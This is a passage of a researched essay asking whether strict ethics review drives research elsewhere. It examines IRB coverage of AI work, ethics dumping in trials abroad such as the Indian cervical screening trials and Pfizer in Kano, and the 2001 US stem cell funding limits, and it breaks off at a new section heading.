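# Does strict review push AI research into places where no one reviews it?

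## What research review covers and how work can leave it

In research review, a committee examines a study before it begins and decides whether it may go ahead, mainly to protect the people who take part. In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB); in many other countries it is called a research ethics committee. Only some researchers have to seek approval. A university psychologist with a government grant normally needs an IRB's approval to test how a message affects people's mood, while a software company can usually run the same test on its own customers without asking anyone outside the firm.

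Stricter review has uncertain effects on risk because projects respond to it in different ways. Some become safer. Some are dropped because of review, which is called *abandonment*. Others move to a setting with less review because review made the original setting burdensome, which is called *displacement*. If the new setting is more dangerous, displacement can undo some or all of the stricter rule's benefit. Whether this would happen to artificial intelligence (AI) research at universities is an open question, since companies and individuals work on many of the same problems without outside approval. Medicine, biology and climate science have had strict rules for longer, and their experience offers some guidance.

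### What an IRB does

The American system began in response to a scandal in Tuskegee, Alabama, where federal researchers had for decades left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to follow the course of the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission. In 1979 the commission's Belmont Report laid down three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The agencies revised it heavily in 2017, and institutions have had to comply with the new version since January 2019.

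According to the Society for Political Methodology's *Encountering your IRB*, a university IRB consists of faculty members and someone from the local community. Members ask whether the researchers have kept risks to participants as low as they can, and whether the expected benefits to participants and society justify the remaining risks. They also check how the researchers will protect privacy and obtain informed consent, which is agreement from people who understand the study's purpose, procedures and risks. The amount of scrutiny varies. An anonymous survey usually counts as "exempt" and needs only an administrative check. A study with minimal risk, such as one that takes a small blood sample, gets "expedited" review. Riskier work, including every trial of a treatment, goes to a meeting of the full board.

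Review became stricter around the turn of the century. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, traces the change to two deaths, one in a 1996 study at the University of Rochester and the other, Jesse Gelsinger's, in a 1999 gene-therapy trial. From 1998 to 2002 HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight prominent institutions, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, for failing to follow proper IRB practices. Universities hired full-time compliance staff, and boards focused more on documentation. IFP describes a rare-disease study that used only stored samples and still waited two and a half years for approval. IFP collected such cases to argue that researchers should be free to choose their own IRB, so this one is weak evidence of the typical wait, but it does show why a researcher might look for a way around the board.

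### Whom the rules bind

Whether the Common Rule covers a study depends mainly on who funds it. Under the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, the rule covers human-subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, in the United States or abroad. An institution that does such research signs a Federalwide Assurance, in which it promises HHS that it will comply and names the responsible IRB.

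Separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, dating from 1981, require IRB review and informed consent for every clinical investigation of a drug, device or other product that the agency regulates, whoever pays for it. A drug company that hopes to sell a medicine in the United States therefore cannot avoid review by funding its own trials.

Many universities go further than federal law requires. The American Association of University Professors' *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* noted that institutions often demand IRB review of all their research on people, including studies without federal funding. Most prominent medical journals also require IRB approval for the work they publish.

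These two sets of federal rules leave a large gap, because neither covers a company that pays for its own study and makes no regulated medical product. Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of users' news feeds is the best-known example. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research?* described an official proposal to apply the Common Rule to every study at an institution that receives government funding, even studies that a drug company paid for. The proposal would not have covered companies that run studies on their own premises. The Congressional Research Service still describes the current rule as governing research that federal agencies support.

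Current policy points toward lighter review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would expand exemptions for some low-risk research. HHS had not published a proposal by September 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan. Enforcement has shrunk as well. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that the federal office overseeing IRBs fell to about 10 staff in 2025, from about 40 at full strength. Any strict review of university AI research would therefore be largely new.

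### Why IRBs seldom review AI research

The Common Rule applies only to research with a "human subject". The regulation defines one as a living person about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses or analyzes it, or obtains, uses, analyzes or generates identifiable private information. Testing whether a model can write malicious code involves no human subjects in this sense, so the rule doesn't cover it, even if the results could be dangerous.

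Most other AI research does use data about people, but two features of the rule keep much of it away from full review. Research on data that do not readily reveal anyone's identity falls outside the definition, and an exemption covers much of the remaining research that reuses existing data. Under the regulation's text, as published by the Social Security Administration, research using identifiable information is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it in a form that does not readily identify the subjects, never contacts them and does not re-identify them. Training a model on public web pages or on medical records stripped of names can easily meet these conditions.

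The fullest official discussion of the problem is SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). SACHRP, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, was a panel of outside experts. It was terminated on March 31, 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. The committee noted that AI developers typically reuse data others collected for another purpose, such as treating patients or running a social network. Collecting the data does not count as research, and reusing it is often exempt. Regulators wrote these exemptions before large-scale data analysis was common, and researchers can now often identify people by combining datasets that seem anonymous on their own. The committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

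Some people argue that gathering data only to train or check an algorithm is not research, because it does not aim at generalizable knowledge. SACHRP accepted this only for an algorithm that will never be applied beyond its original dataset. The committee reasoned that a tool meant for wider use resembles a new diagnostic test and should receive the same degree of oversight.

Even a study that reaches a board would probably get a light review. SACHRP expected IRBs to class most such work as minimal risk, give it expedited review and waive consent. It also noted that, under the regulation, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, and that most boards take this to exclude harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of bias. The main dangers of advanced AI fall on people outside the study, whom an IRB does not protect. By the same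 reading of the regulation, a board would ignore the chance that a stranger might one day misuse a published model.

It is harder to decide whether people hired to label data or judge a model's outputs are human subjects, because researchers do interact with them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that the answer depends on whether the data are about the workers themselves. Workers who mark the parts of speech in a text supply information about language, which makes them more like temporary members of the research team. Workers were plainly human subjects in a study where researchers asked each of them to write seven truths and seven lies, then compared deceptive habits by age and gender.

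The same paper cites a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them, about 2%, mentioned IRB review or an exemption. The figure doesn't measure evasion, because many of the 703 had no human subjects and some teams may have obtained approval without mentioning it. But Kaushik and colleagues stress that researchers at institutions bound by the rule may not declare their own human-subjects studies exempt; an IRB must certify the exemption.

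The first question is whether a study has human subjects at all, and the researchers often decide this themselves. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about IRB approval. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), the researchers answered "not applicable" for their paid annotators, citing their institution's guidelines. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the same answer for two unpaid labmates who rated model outputs, because the researchers considered formal review unnecessary. Both tasks look harmless, but a team with a riskier study would fill in the same form.

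Existing IRB rules have rarely obstructed AI research at universities, so they can hardly have driven much of it out. Moving a project that trains models on public text to a company also removes little IRB protection. A new rule that required approval because of what a model might do would be a far heavier burden, and its effects have to be judged using evidence from other fields.

### Routes out of review

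The most obvious way for a project to leave research review is to move to a company, but how much review it escapes depends on the field. In drug development, the FDA's rules also apply to companies, so changing employers alone avoids little review. In AI, social science and consumer technology, a company that funds its own research usually needs no outside approval.

Moving a study abroad does not exempt it from the Common Rule if a US agency pays for it, as *Considerations for the Use of Human Participants in Vector Biology Research* explains to scientists who study mosquitoes and other disease carriers overseas. The rule generally does not apply if the funder is foreign and the study uses no US government resources or staff. The host country may have its own review committees, which may be as demanding as American ones, or it may have none.

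A person who works outside any institution has signed no assurance and has no employer to demand compliance. Someone who experiments at home with private money and doesn't plan to seek FDA approval or publish in a medical journal may never face IRB review. Cost and equipment limit what such a person can do, so this route is far more practical for writing software than for running a clinical trial.

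In the last route, researchers stay where they are and keep some or all of the work away from the board. Sometimes classifying the work as something other than research is enough, and the classification may be legitimate. *Mentorship among healthcare researchers* reports a survey of 120 investigators and staff at a Veterans Health Administration research center. A hospital committee classified the project as quality improvement rather than research, so it needed no IRB review.

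Kaushik and colleagues describe how researchers could deliberately avoid review by splitting a study in two. One team collects data about crowdworkers and releases an anonymous version without analyzing the workers themselves. The same team or another one then analyzes the workers using the released data. Under some universities' policies, neither half needs review, although a single study that did both would, even if it put the workers through exactly the same procedures.

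Researchers can also deceive the board. *The IRB paradox* (Keith-Spiegel and Koocher, 2005) argues that overprotective boards can encourage this. Drawing on organizational justice, the study of how people respond to fair and unfair treatment at work, it argues that investigators who feel wronged by a board may feel entitled to mislead it, and that boards will rarely find out. The two psychologists had mailed more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires, largely to scientists with federal health grants, and Koocher estimated that 400 to 600 people replied. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), a trade-press report on the work, includes some of their stories. Some investigators padded their applications with dull detail and left out the controversial parts. Another routinely began collecting data before approval arrived. The stories show that such things happen, but the report gives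 no figure for how often. Koocher also described abandonment, saying that high barriers keep some reasonable research from happening at all.

A survey of ethnographers suggests that burden is a minor reason for skipping ethics review. *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight* (Wynn, 2011) reports replies from 315 researchers, mostly anthropologists in five English-speaking countries. Of these, 59% always sought ethics approval, 17% usually, 6% sometimes, 6% rarely and 13% never. Only 12 people said they stayed away because the process was too daunting, tedious, inconvenient or unreasonable, and another 11 because it would not make their work more ethical. Some respondents came from universities with no review system. Wynn recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and people with strong feelings about ethics boards may have been more likely to answer, so the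 percentages may not hold for ethnographers in general.

Two other surveys are even weaker evidence of avoidance. In a pilot survey of medical teachers, *Being uninformed on informed consent*, 43% of those at research-intensive schools and 22% of those at community-based schools said that, in a hypothetical case, they would submit a conference abstract without involving the IRB. Chance could explain that gap in a sample of about 120. *Researcher awareness and submission practices to ethics committees in Saudi Arabia* found that 342 of 870 researchers had never submitted a protocol, but some of them may never have studied people and so had nothing to submit. None of the surveys here reliably measures how often strict review leads scientists to evade it.

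### What would show that review caused a move

Three quantities determine whether a stricter rule reduces danger. The first two are the share of projects that move to a less reviewed setting and the share that researchers drop, both measured among projects that would have gone ahead under the old rule. The dropped share is especially hard to estimate because a study that never happened leaves no publication. The third is the *destination risk*, which is how dangerous a project is in its new setting compared with its risk before the stricter rule. A project may become more dangerous, as when an experiment moves from a hospital to a kitchen, or less dangerous, if it moves from a university laboratory to a company with better security or more experienced staff.

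These figures don't mean much unless review caused the change. The best test would be to randomly assign strict review to some institutions and light review to others, but there is little sign that anyone has tried this. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* of ethics review covered 198 papers and found no controlled trials. Most of the papers relied on surveys or administrative records. Evidence on whether strict review pushes research elsewhere therefore has to come from less direct sources.

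Timing is the easiest to check. If work began leaving universities years before a rule appeared, something else started the movement. A departure soon after the rule is better evidence that the rule caused it, but still open to doubt, because governments often tighten rules when a field is booming or in disgrace, and either can send researchers elsewhere.

A comparison group helps with that problem. Suppose a rule covers only federally funded laboratories. An analyst can compare the change in their output with the change in output at similar laboratories that the rule doesn't cover, a method called difference-in-differences. Any boom or scandal that affects both groups equally then drops out of the comparison. But if projects move from the restricted laboratories to the unrestricted ones, the method exaggerates the effect of the rule, because output falls in one group and rises in the other.

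Researchers can also say why they moved. Their testimony is most useful when they gave it at the time and had nothing to gain from it. A founder lobbying for lighter regulation has an incentive to blame the regulator, and a scientist who has evaded a rule has reason to keep quiet. Testimony can also be evidence against displacement, as in Wynn's survey, where few of those who skipped review blamed its burden.

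The most direct evidence that a rule has displaced research is the same project reappearing elsewhere, with the same methods and preferably the same people. Tracking only the people can mislead, because a biologist who leaves a university after a ban may take up unrelated work at a company and abandon the banned project. A project can also reappear under new people, who may have taken it over because of the rule or may have been planning it already. If they were already planning it, the rule didn't displace the project, since their version would have gone ahead anyway.

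## Clinical trials moved to poorer countries

Moving a clinical trial to a poorer country rarely avoids review, because most such countries require approval from an ethics committee. But the committee may have less money, fewer staff or less power to refuse. *Ethics dumping* means carrying out abroad, usually in a poorer country, research that the home country would bar or restrict. The European Commission coined the term in 2014, the first year of its Horizon 2020 research fund, according to *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021). The Commission worried that European organizations would do work outside the European Union that Europeans would not accept at home. Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares (2017), in *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries*, trace the word "dumping" to trade, where a company dumps goods by selling them abroad for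 less than it charges at home.

Doris Schroeder is an ethicist who helped write a code of conduct against the practice. In an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, she wrote that unethical research takes place when researchers from rich countries have access to places with weak laws and weak enforcement of ethics rules. The practice requires strong rules in one place, weaker rules in another, and someone who uses the difference. The difference alone is weak evidence of the practice, because rules differ between almost any two countries and a trial can move abroad for unrelated reasons.

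### Evasion and ignorance

One of the clearest examples of deliberate evasion involves animal research. In 2013 the British press reported that a neuroscientist at a UK university was experimenting on primates in Nairobi, Kenya, to study treatments for conditions such as stroke and spinal cord injury. He accepted that Britain would not have allowed the research. The Nairobi facility also used animals caught in the wild, which UK rules prohibit. Schroeder and colleagues treat the case as a deliberate attempt to get around British law. It is fairly good evidence of displacement because there was a specific legal barrier and the researcher acknowledged it. The evidence would be stronger if he had first planned the same experiments in Britain.

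Schroeder's *What is ethics dumping?* distinguishes such evasion from accepting lower standards in the belief that this helps vulnerable people, and from not knowing how to behave in an unfamiliar place. A genome study published in 2010 is an example of the last. The team took samples from San people in Namibia without the approval of the community's leaders, who later objected to some of the published conclusions as private and discriminatory. Stricter review at home would not have driven such a project abroad, because the San were its subject. It might have prevented the mistake if the home committee had asked about community approval.

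Schroeder and colleagues analyzed 28 cases of ethics dumping and found double standards in some and patronizing conduct or poor preparation in others. The collection included only cases that led to harm or exploitation and involved conduct that the researchers' home country would have restricted or considered unethical. Because the cases were selected this way, they help explain how ethics dumping happens, but they can't show how common it is or whether stricter rules at home make it more common.

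### The cervical screening trials in India

Schroeder's most serious example is a set of three cervical cancer screening trials that began in India between 1998 and 2000. Rich countries have long screened for the disease with the Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from the cervix for precancerous changes. Major Indian hospitals offered the test, but most poor women never had it. The trials tested cheaper methods, mainly visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA), in which a health worker applies diluted vinegar to the cervix and looks for tissue that turns white.

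Each trial randomly assigned whole slum neighborhoods or groups of villages to screening or to a control group. Women in the control groups received health information and could seek screening on their own, but the researchers did not offer it. The table gives the number of women in each trial and the cervical cancer deaths that the investigators had reported by 2013, as compiled in Suba's *US-funded measurements of cervical cancer death rates in India* (2014) and Open Magazine's *Ethics on trial*.

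| | Mumbai | Osmanabad | Dindigul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year begun | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
| Main funder | US National Cancer Institute | Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation |
| Women offered screening | 75,360 | 100,258 | 49,311 |
| Deaths among them | 67 | 144 | 83 |
| Women not offered screening | 76,178 | 31,488 | 30,958 |
| Deaths among them | 98 | 64 | 92 |

In Mumbai, Tata Memorial Hospital, one of India's leading cancer centers, offered women four rounds of VIA, two years apart. Deaths from cervical cancer were 31% lower in the screened group. In Dindigul, a rural district in the south, one round of VIA cut deaths by 35%.

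*HPV Test vs Cytologic Testing or Visual Inspection* (Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues, 2009) reported on the Osmanabad trial, which compared a control group with women who received one round of VIA, a Pap smear or a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer. There were 34 deaths in the HPV group, 54 in the Pap group, 56 in the VIA group and 64 in the control group. Only the HPV group did significantly better than the controls.

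Screening would not have prevented all of the 254 deaths in the three control groups, a figure critics often cite. If women in each control group had died at the same rate as those in the most successful screened group in the same trial, there would have been about 150 deaths, or roughly 100 fewer. This is a crude estimate that ignores differences in age and length of follow-up. It also compares the trials with offering every woman screening. Without the trials, few women would have been offered it. Only eight of the 131,746 eligible women in Osmanabad had ever had a cervical screening test.

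### Who approved the trials, and what the committees missed

All this research went through review. The Osmanabad protocol had approval from committees at Tata Memorial Centre, the local cancer hospital and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (the World Health Organization's cancer agency in France). In Mumbai, the hospital's own ethics committees approved the trial. Surendra Shastri, who led it, told Open Magazine that review boards at the hospital and the National Cancer Institute had carefully reviewed its ethics.

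In 2011 Eric Suba, an American pathologist who had run a Pap smear program in Vietnam, complained about the Mumbai trial to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs. OHRP had authority over the trial because the US government had funded it. It found that the researchers had not adequately told women about Pap smears and mammography, the alternatives to the study's tests, and had not given them this information in writing. (The trial also tested breast examinations by health workers.) In a letter of January 2013, HHS also noted that minutes were missing for numerous meetings of the hospital's IRB, and that one meeting in April 2007 lacked a quorum.

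The trial's consent forms gave different information in different languages. A lawyer obtained the forms in 2015 under India's Right to Information Act, and Chakravarthi (2025) compared them in *Ethical issues in a cluster randomised controlled trial*. The English form mentioned that Pap smears and mammograms were available at some Indian centers, but the form in Marathi, the main local language, did not. The English form listed examinations every 24 months for eight years, and the Marathi form listed them every 18 months for six years. About 45% of the women spoke neither Marathi nor English as their main language, and the hospital supplied no forms in other languages. The investigators maintained that staff had told every woman about Pap smears in person. Shastri said that listing tests the women could not easily get would have been like insulting them.

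According to Chakravarthi, the hospital's own scientific review committee also warned in 2009 that the trial was unethical for the control group and said that this part should stop, but it continued. Chakravarthi takes this from a paper by Suba and two co-authors, who used documents released under US freedom of information law. An earlier paper by the same three, *Unethical randomised controlled trial of cervical screening in India* (Suba, Ortega and Mutch, 2017), appeared online by mistake before its legal review was complete, and the journal withdrew it on legal advice. The journal's notice gives no scientific reason, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether the criticism was right.

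The published results were also incomplete. *Erratum* (Shastri, Mittra and colleagues, 2022) disclosed that in the first round the investigators had screened 6,335 women by eye alone and another 13,457 with weaker acid than the main paper described. They argued that this did not affect the conclusions, because the analysis compared everyone assigned to screening with everyone who was not. They are probably right about the mortality result, since a weaker test would tend to make screening look less effective. The omission is still substantial for a trial with so many layers of oversight.

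### Was it evasion?

The deeper dispute is over the unscreened groups. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical research ethics, generally requires researchers to test a new method against the best proven one. It allows an untreated group only in limited circumstances, and not where this would expose people to serious or irreversible harm. Suba argues that nobody seriously doubted that screening prevents cervical cancer, so there was nothing to learn from counting deaths among unscreened women. He also argues that fully informed women would have left the control groups and sought a test. In his view, all three control groups should have received screening by 2007, when the Dindigul results showed that VIA saved lives. Researchers did not start offering VIA to the Mumbai control group until 2012.

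The investigators replied that the relevant comparison was with the care Indian women actually received, which was usually none. Indian officials had estimated that even with twelve times as many trained staff, Pap smears could reach only a quarter of eligible women. No randomized trial had shown that VIA by health workers reduced deaths, and the investigators thought a government would want such evidence before paying for a national program. Suba answered that policymakers at the World Bank had approved routine VIA screening in Tamil Nadu in 2004, before any of the death rates were available.

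Suba's argument is stronger than his opponents' on consent, where OHRP agreed with him, but the dispute over the trial's design is closer. A trial of VIA against Pap smears would have given every woman a test, but it would not have measured how much a cheap screening program improves on no screening, a question that mattered to a poor state.

There is little sign that American rules drove the trials to India, even if the design was wrong. Nobody has produced a rejected US application, and a trial in a country with widespread Pap screening could not have answered the question. Local doctors ran the studies and wanted the results for their own reasons. Sandhya Srinivasan, an editor at the *Indian Journal of Medical Ethics*, told Open Magazine that none of the three would have been allowed in the United States. That may well be true, but it only establishes a double standard. Rules displace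 a project only if it would have gone ahead at home without them. Schroeder herself lists the trials among cases where researchers lowered their standards in the belief that they were helping.

OHRP's authority depended more clearly on a trial's funding than on its location. It could investigate the trial in Mumbai. The Gates Foundation, a private body, funded the other two trials, so OHRP had no authority over them, although they also had unscreened control groups. Even in the Mumbai case, according to Suba, OHRP decided that a trial with no real scientific uncertainty would not break HHS rules. It could therefore object to the consent forms but not to the control group itself.

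### Pfizer's trial in Kano

The drug company Pfizer ran a trial in Nigeria with weaker review and a more direct commercial purpose. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people, Pfizer sent a team to a hospital in the city of Kano. The team gave about 100 children the company's experimental antibiotic Trovan and about 100 others ceftriaxone, a standard treatment. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the other, and some survivors had lasting disabilities. These counts don't show that Trovan was more lethal, although critics accused Pfizer of giving the comparison group too little ceftriaxone.

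Pfizer had a letter of approval from the hospital's ethics committee. The hospital's director later said the hospital had no such committee at the time, and the trial's local leader, a Nigerian doctor, acknowledged that the letter had probably been backdated. Families said nobody had told them the drug was experimental. Pfizer said it had obtained oral consent and had acted properly. In 2009 it agreed to pay $75 million to settle claims by the state of Kano, without admitting wrongdoing.

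Pfizer went to Kano because the United States had no meningitis epidemic on that scale, so American review probably didn't cause the move. The risk at the destination was still high, because weak oversight allowed the company to run the trial as it did.

Companies do not always choose trial sites because patients are there. Schroeder and colleagues describe a company's plan to test an Ebola vaccine on 200 adults and 200 children in an African country that had had no Ebola cases. The consent documents stated that participants would receive an Ebola vaccine, but did not make clear that it was only a candidate. The study was put on hold after members of the public raised concerns.

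### How many trials move, and why

In 2010, the inspector general of HHS reported that 80% of the applications for drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 contained data from foreign trials. More than half of all the trial sites and participants were outside the United States. The FDA had inspected 1.9% of the domestic sites and 0.7% of the foreign ones. The inspector general also warned that companies were running early trials abroad without first notifying the FDA, which might not learn of them until much later.

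These figures are old, and they count all trials held abroad, not just those that moved there from the United States. A company may use foreign sites because it wants to sell the drug there or needs more patients than one country can provide. Western Europe, where ethics committees also review trials, had more of the foreign sites than any other region. The inspection rates are more worrying, but the FDA inspected fewer than one in fifty sites even in the United States, so a company would have gained little by going abroad to avoid inspectors.

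Novoa-Heckel and colleagues give several reasons for moving trials to poorer countries. Costs are lower. Hospitals have many patients who have never been treated for their illness, which speeds recruitment and makes the results easier to interpret. Such patients are scarce in rich countries, and every month of delay costs a company sales. The researchers also list lighter review as a motive, comparing sponsors to a child who asks the more lenient parent for permission. The comparison is plausible, but they don't measure how much each motive matters, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet systematically studied why the practice persists.

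The motives are hard to separate because the same country often offers lower costs, faster recruitment and weaker review. Lower costs and faster recruitment would attract trials even if ethics review were the same everywhere, so they are probably enough to explain much of the movement. Review may matter more for the few studies that a home committee would refuse outright, such as the primate experiments in Nairobi. For an ordinary drug trial, the speed of approval probably matters more than the chance of getting a bad study past a weak committee.

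Early-stage trials in Australia show that trials can start quickly without weak review. In the United States, a company must submit an application with detailed laboratory, animal and manufacturing data to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people. In Australia, most such trials need only the approval of a human research ethics committee and of the institution where they take place, followed by a notification to the national drug regulator. A company can often start within a couple of months. Small companies may also get a tax refund of up to 43.5% of what they spend on eligible research, so Australia too can offer both savings and speed.

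These companies have avoided an FDA application, but an independent committee still reviews the protocol and the consent form before anyone takes the drug. Whether participants face more risk depends largely on how well the committee can judge the toxicology, which FDA specialists would otherwise assess. Australia has a wealthy health system and experienced trial units, so the added risk is probably small. If American rules caused such a move, it would be a mild form of displacement, with little resemblance to Kano.

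### Rules that apply abroad

Governments and funders have tried to close the gap by attaching conditions, mainly to grants and to permission to sell a drug. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund since 2021, who plan work outside the EU must confirm that at least one member state would have allowed the same activities. This would stop a European team from using an EU grant for an experiment that every member state bans, but one permissive country is enough to satisfy the rule. The rule also wouldn't stop a trial that is legal but treats its participants badly.

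The FDA's main rule for foreign trial data, 21 CFR 312.120, applies when a company submits data from a trial that it ran without an FDA application. The rule, in its current form since 2008, requires the trial to have been well designed and to have followed good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials. This includes approval by an independent ethics committee before the trial starts, continuing review, and informed consent. The company has to identify the committee, summarize its decision and explain how it obtained consent. The FDA must also be able to check the data through an inspection if necessary.

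In 2008 the FDA removed the regulation's reference to the Declaration of Helsinki. Critics saw this as a retreat, because the declaration limits the use of placebos more tightly than good clinical practice does. The rule still gives companies a strong reason to obtain review abroad, because the American market is so valuable. It has little influence over sponsors that don't need the data for an application, such as a hospital testing vinegar, or that ignore the rules from the start, as happened with a herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Because it does so few inspections, the FDA also relies heavily on documents, which may prove little, as the Kano letter shows.

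The broadest of these rules is the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, produced by TRUST, an EU-funded project that ran from 2015 to 2018. Its 23 articles cover all fields of research. They prohibit double standards, require researchers to involve local partners throughout a study, and rule out illiteracy or language barriers as an excuse for withholding information. Animal experiments must meet the higher of the two countries' welfare standards, so a project under the code could not have used the looser rules in Nairobi. If researchers and local people can't agree on an acceptable way to do a study, the study should not take place.

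The European Commission adopted the code in 2018, and reviewers used it to examine applications to Horizon 2020. A European partnership that funds trials in Africa adopted it too, followed by the University of Cape Town in 2019. Schroeder and colleagues, who helped write the code, call its success "stunning" and report that researchers were applying it in more than 40 countries by September 2020. That figure comes from funding data, so it shows where projects covered by the code were taking place but not whether the code changed how anyone behaved. Schroeder and colleagues do not compare research before and after the code.

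There is some evidence that outside requirements affect researchers' behavior, though not always as intended. Schroeder reports that some researchers sought ethics approval only after finishing a study in another country, when they learned they could not publish without it. Chairs of Kenyan ethics committees have described visiting researchers who insisted that approval at home made local approval unnecessary. In both cases researchers treated review as a formality, and a rule that requires only proof of approval can encourage this.

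The Mumbai trial is better evidence that conditions on funding can have an effect. After OHRP intervened, the hospital wrote new procedures for its IRB, and the IRB decided that women should be told about Pap smears and mammography and that the control group should be offered VIA. But OHRP acted 14 years after the trial began, and only because someone complained. Shastri told Open Magazine that the offer of screening followed from the trial's results and had nothing to do with OHRP. A funder can also refuse to pay for certain work abroad, as the US government did in May 2025 for some dangerous biological research in certain countries.

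## Stem cell and pathogen research under rules tied to US federal money

The US government has also used its money to restrict research at home. A funding condition binds only the people who take the money, so a scientist who finds another funder can usually carry on legally. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and two teams have since measured what happened to the field. Since 2014 the government has also used funding conditions to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous, where the possible harm is far greater and the data are far poorer.

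### The 2001 stem cell policy

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, which makes them promising for basic research and for treating disease. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues were the first to isolate them from human embryos. Many people objected because the process destroyed the embryos. Congress had already barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Thomson therefore used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, so the field had private support from the beginning.

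In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that would have allowed grants for work on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Bush took office before NIH had awarded any, and his administration put the applications on hold. On August 9, 2001, he announced a compromise under which federal money could support research on lines that already existed, but not the creation of new lines or research on them. The policy did not limit private, state or local money.

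Most of the eligible lines contained mouse cells, so few were of much use for developing treatments. To study newer lines with private money while keeping a federal grant for the old ones, scientists had to run two physically and organizationally separate laboratories. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

### How economists measured the effect

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much stem cell research Americans would have produced without Bush's 2001 policy, and compared that with what they did produce. They used this comparison because a drop in American papers after 2001 could have had other causes. Other countries were investing more in science, and the September 11 attacks came a month after Bush announced the policy.

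The economists started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. An NIH report of June 2001 had named 110 important stem cell papers, of which 17 were about human embryonic cells, and 16 of those were in the citation database the economists used. They then found the later papers, up to 2007, that cited any of the 16, and treated each citation as a sign that somebody was building on the earlier work. This is a reasonable measure in such a young field, because almost any new study had to cite at least one of the founding papers, but it would miss research that took an entirely new approach.

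Next they sorted the citations by year and by whether the citing paper's contact author worked in the United States. They did the same for just over 50 founding papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a process by which cells silence particular genes. RNAi was a good comparison because its breakthrough also came from the United States in 1998 and caused similar excitement, but the government put no special conditions on its funding. The techniques were also so different that few stem cell scientists could easily switch to RNAi. Before 2001, the US share of citing papers was similar in both fields.

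The last step was a difference-in-differences calculation. Let *S* be the number of American papers for every foreign paper in stem cell research, and let *R* be the same ratio in RNAi research. The estimated effect is then, in simplified form:

Effect = (*S* after ÷ *S* before) ÷ (*R* after ÷ *R* before)

A result of 1 means the policy made no difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, *S* fell from 1 to 0.54, while *R* fell from 1 to 0.9 because other countries were catching up in biology generally. The effect would be 0.54 ÷ 0.9, or 0.6, meaning American stem cell research was 40% below its expected level. The economists estimated the actual effect with a regression for count data, which also adjusted for the calendar year, the age of each founding paper and how often scientists cited it overall.

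### A sharp fall and a recovery

Furman and colleagues estimated that American output was 35–40% below the expected level in the years after the policy. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–2003, then narrowed to 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The policy itself cannot explain most of the fall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. The economists suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers, who did not know whether federal grants would come at all. If so, the prospect of a strict rule can reduce research before anyone has written the rule.

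Over the whole period, the shortfall averaged about 33% at the 25 leading research universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fared better than those by purely American teams, falling below the expected level in 2001 but not afterward.

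The leading universities probably recovered because they could raise private money. Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists kept their embryonic work in separate laboratories to comply with the federal rule. State governments also provided money, but too late to have started the recovery. New Jersey was the first to award research grants, in December 2005.

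The 35–40% figure is less certain than it looks because it compares Americans with the rest of the world. It therefore grows if foreign scientists expand their work to take advantage of an American retreat, as some did. Several people whom a doctoral student interviewed in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had made the field attractive to enter. Part of the measured gap may therefore be extra foreign research rather than a loss in the United States.

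The result also depends on which field is used for comparison. When Furman and colleagues replaced RNAi with research on adult and animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, the American shortfall was statistically significant only in 2002 and 2003. They preferred RNAi because scientists who couldn't get money for human embryonic cells might easily switch to mouse cells. But such switching would have increased American work on mouse cells and made the gap look larger, and the gap they found was smaller. American stem cell research in general may have been falling behind for reasons that had little to do with embryos.

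### The whole decade

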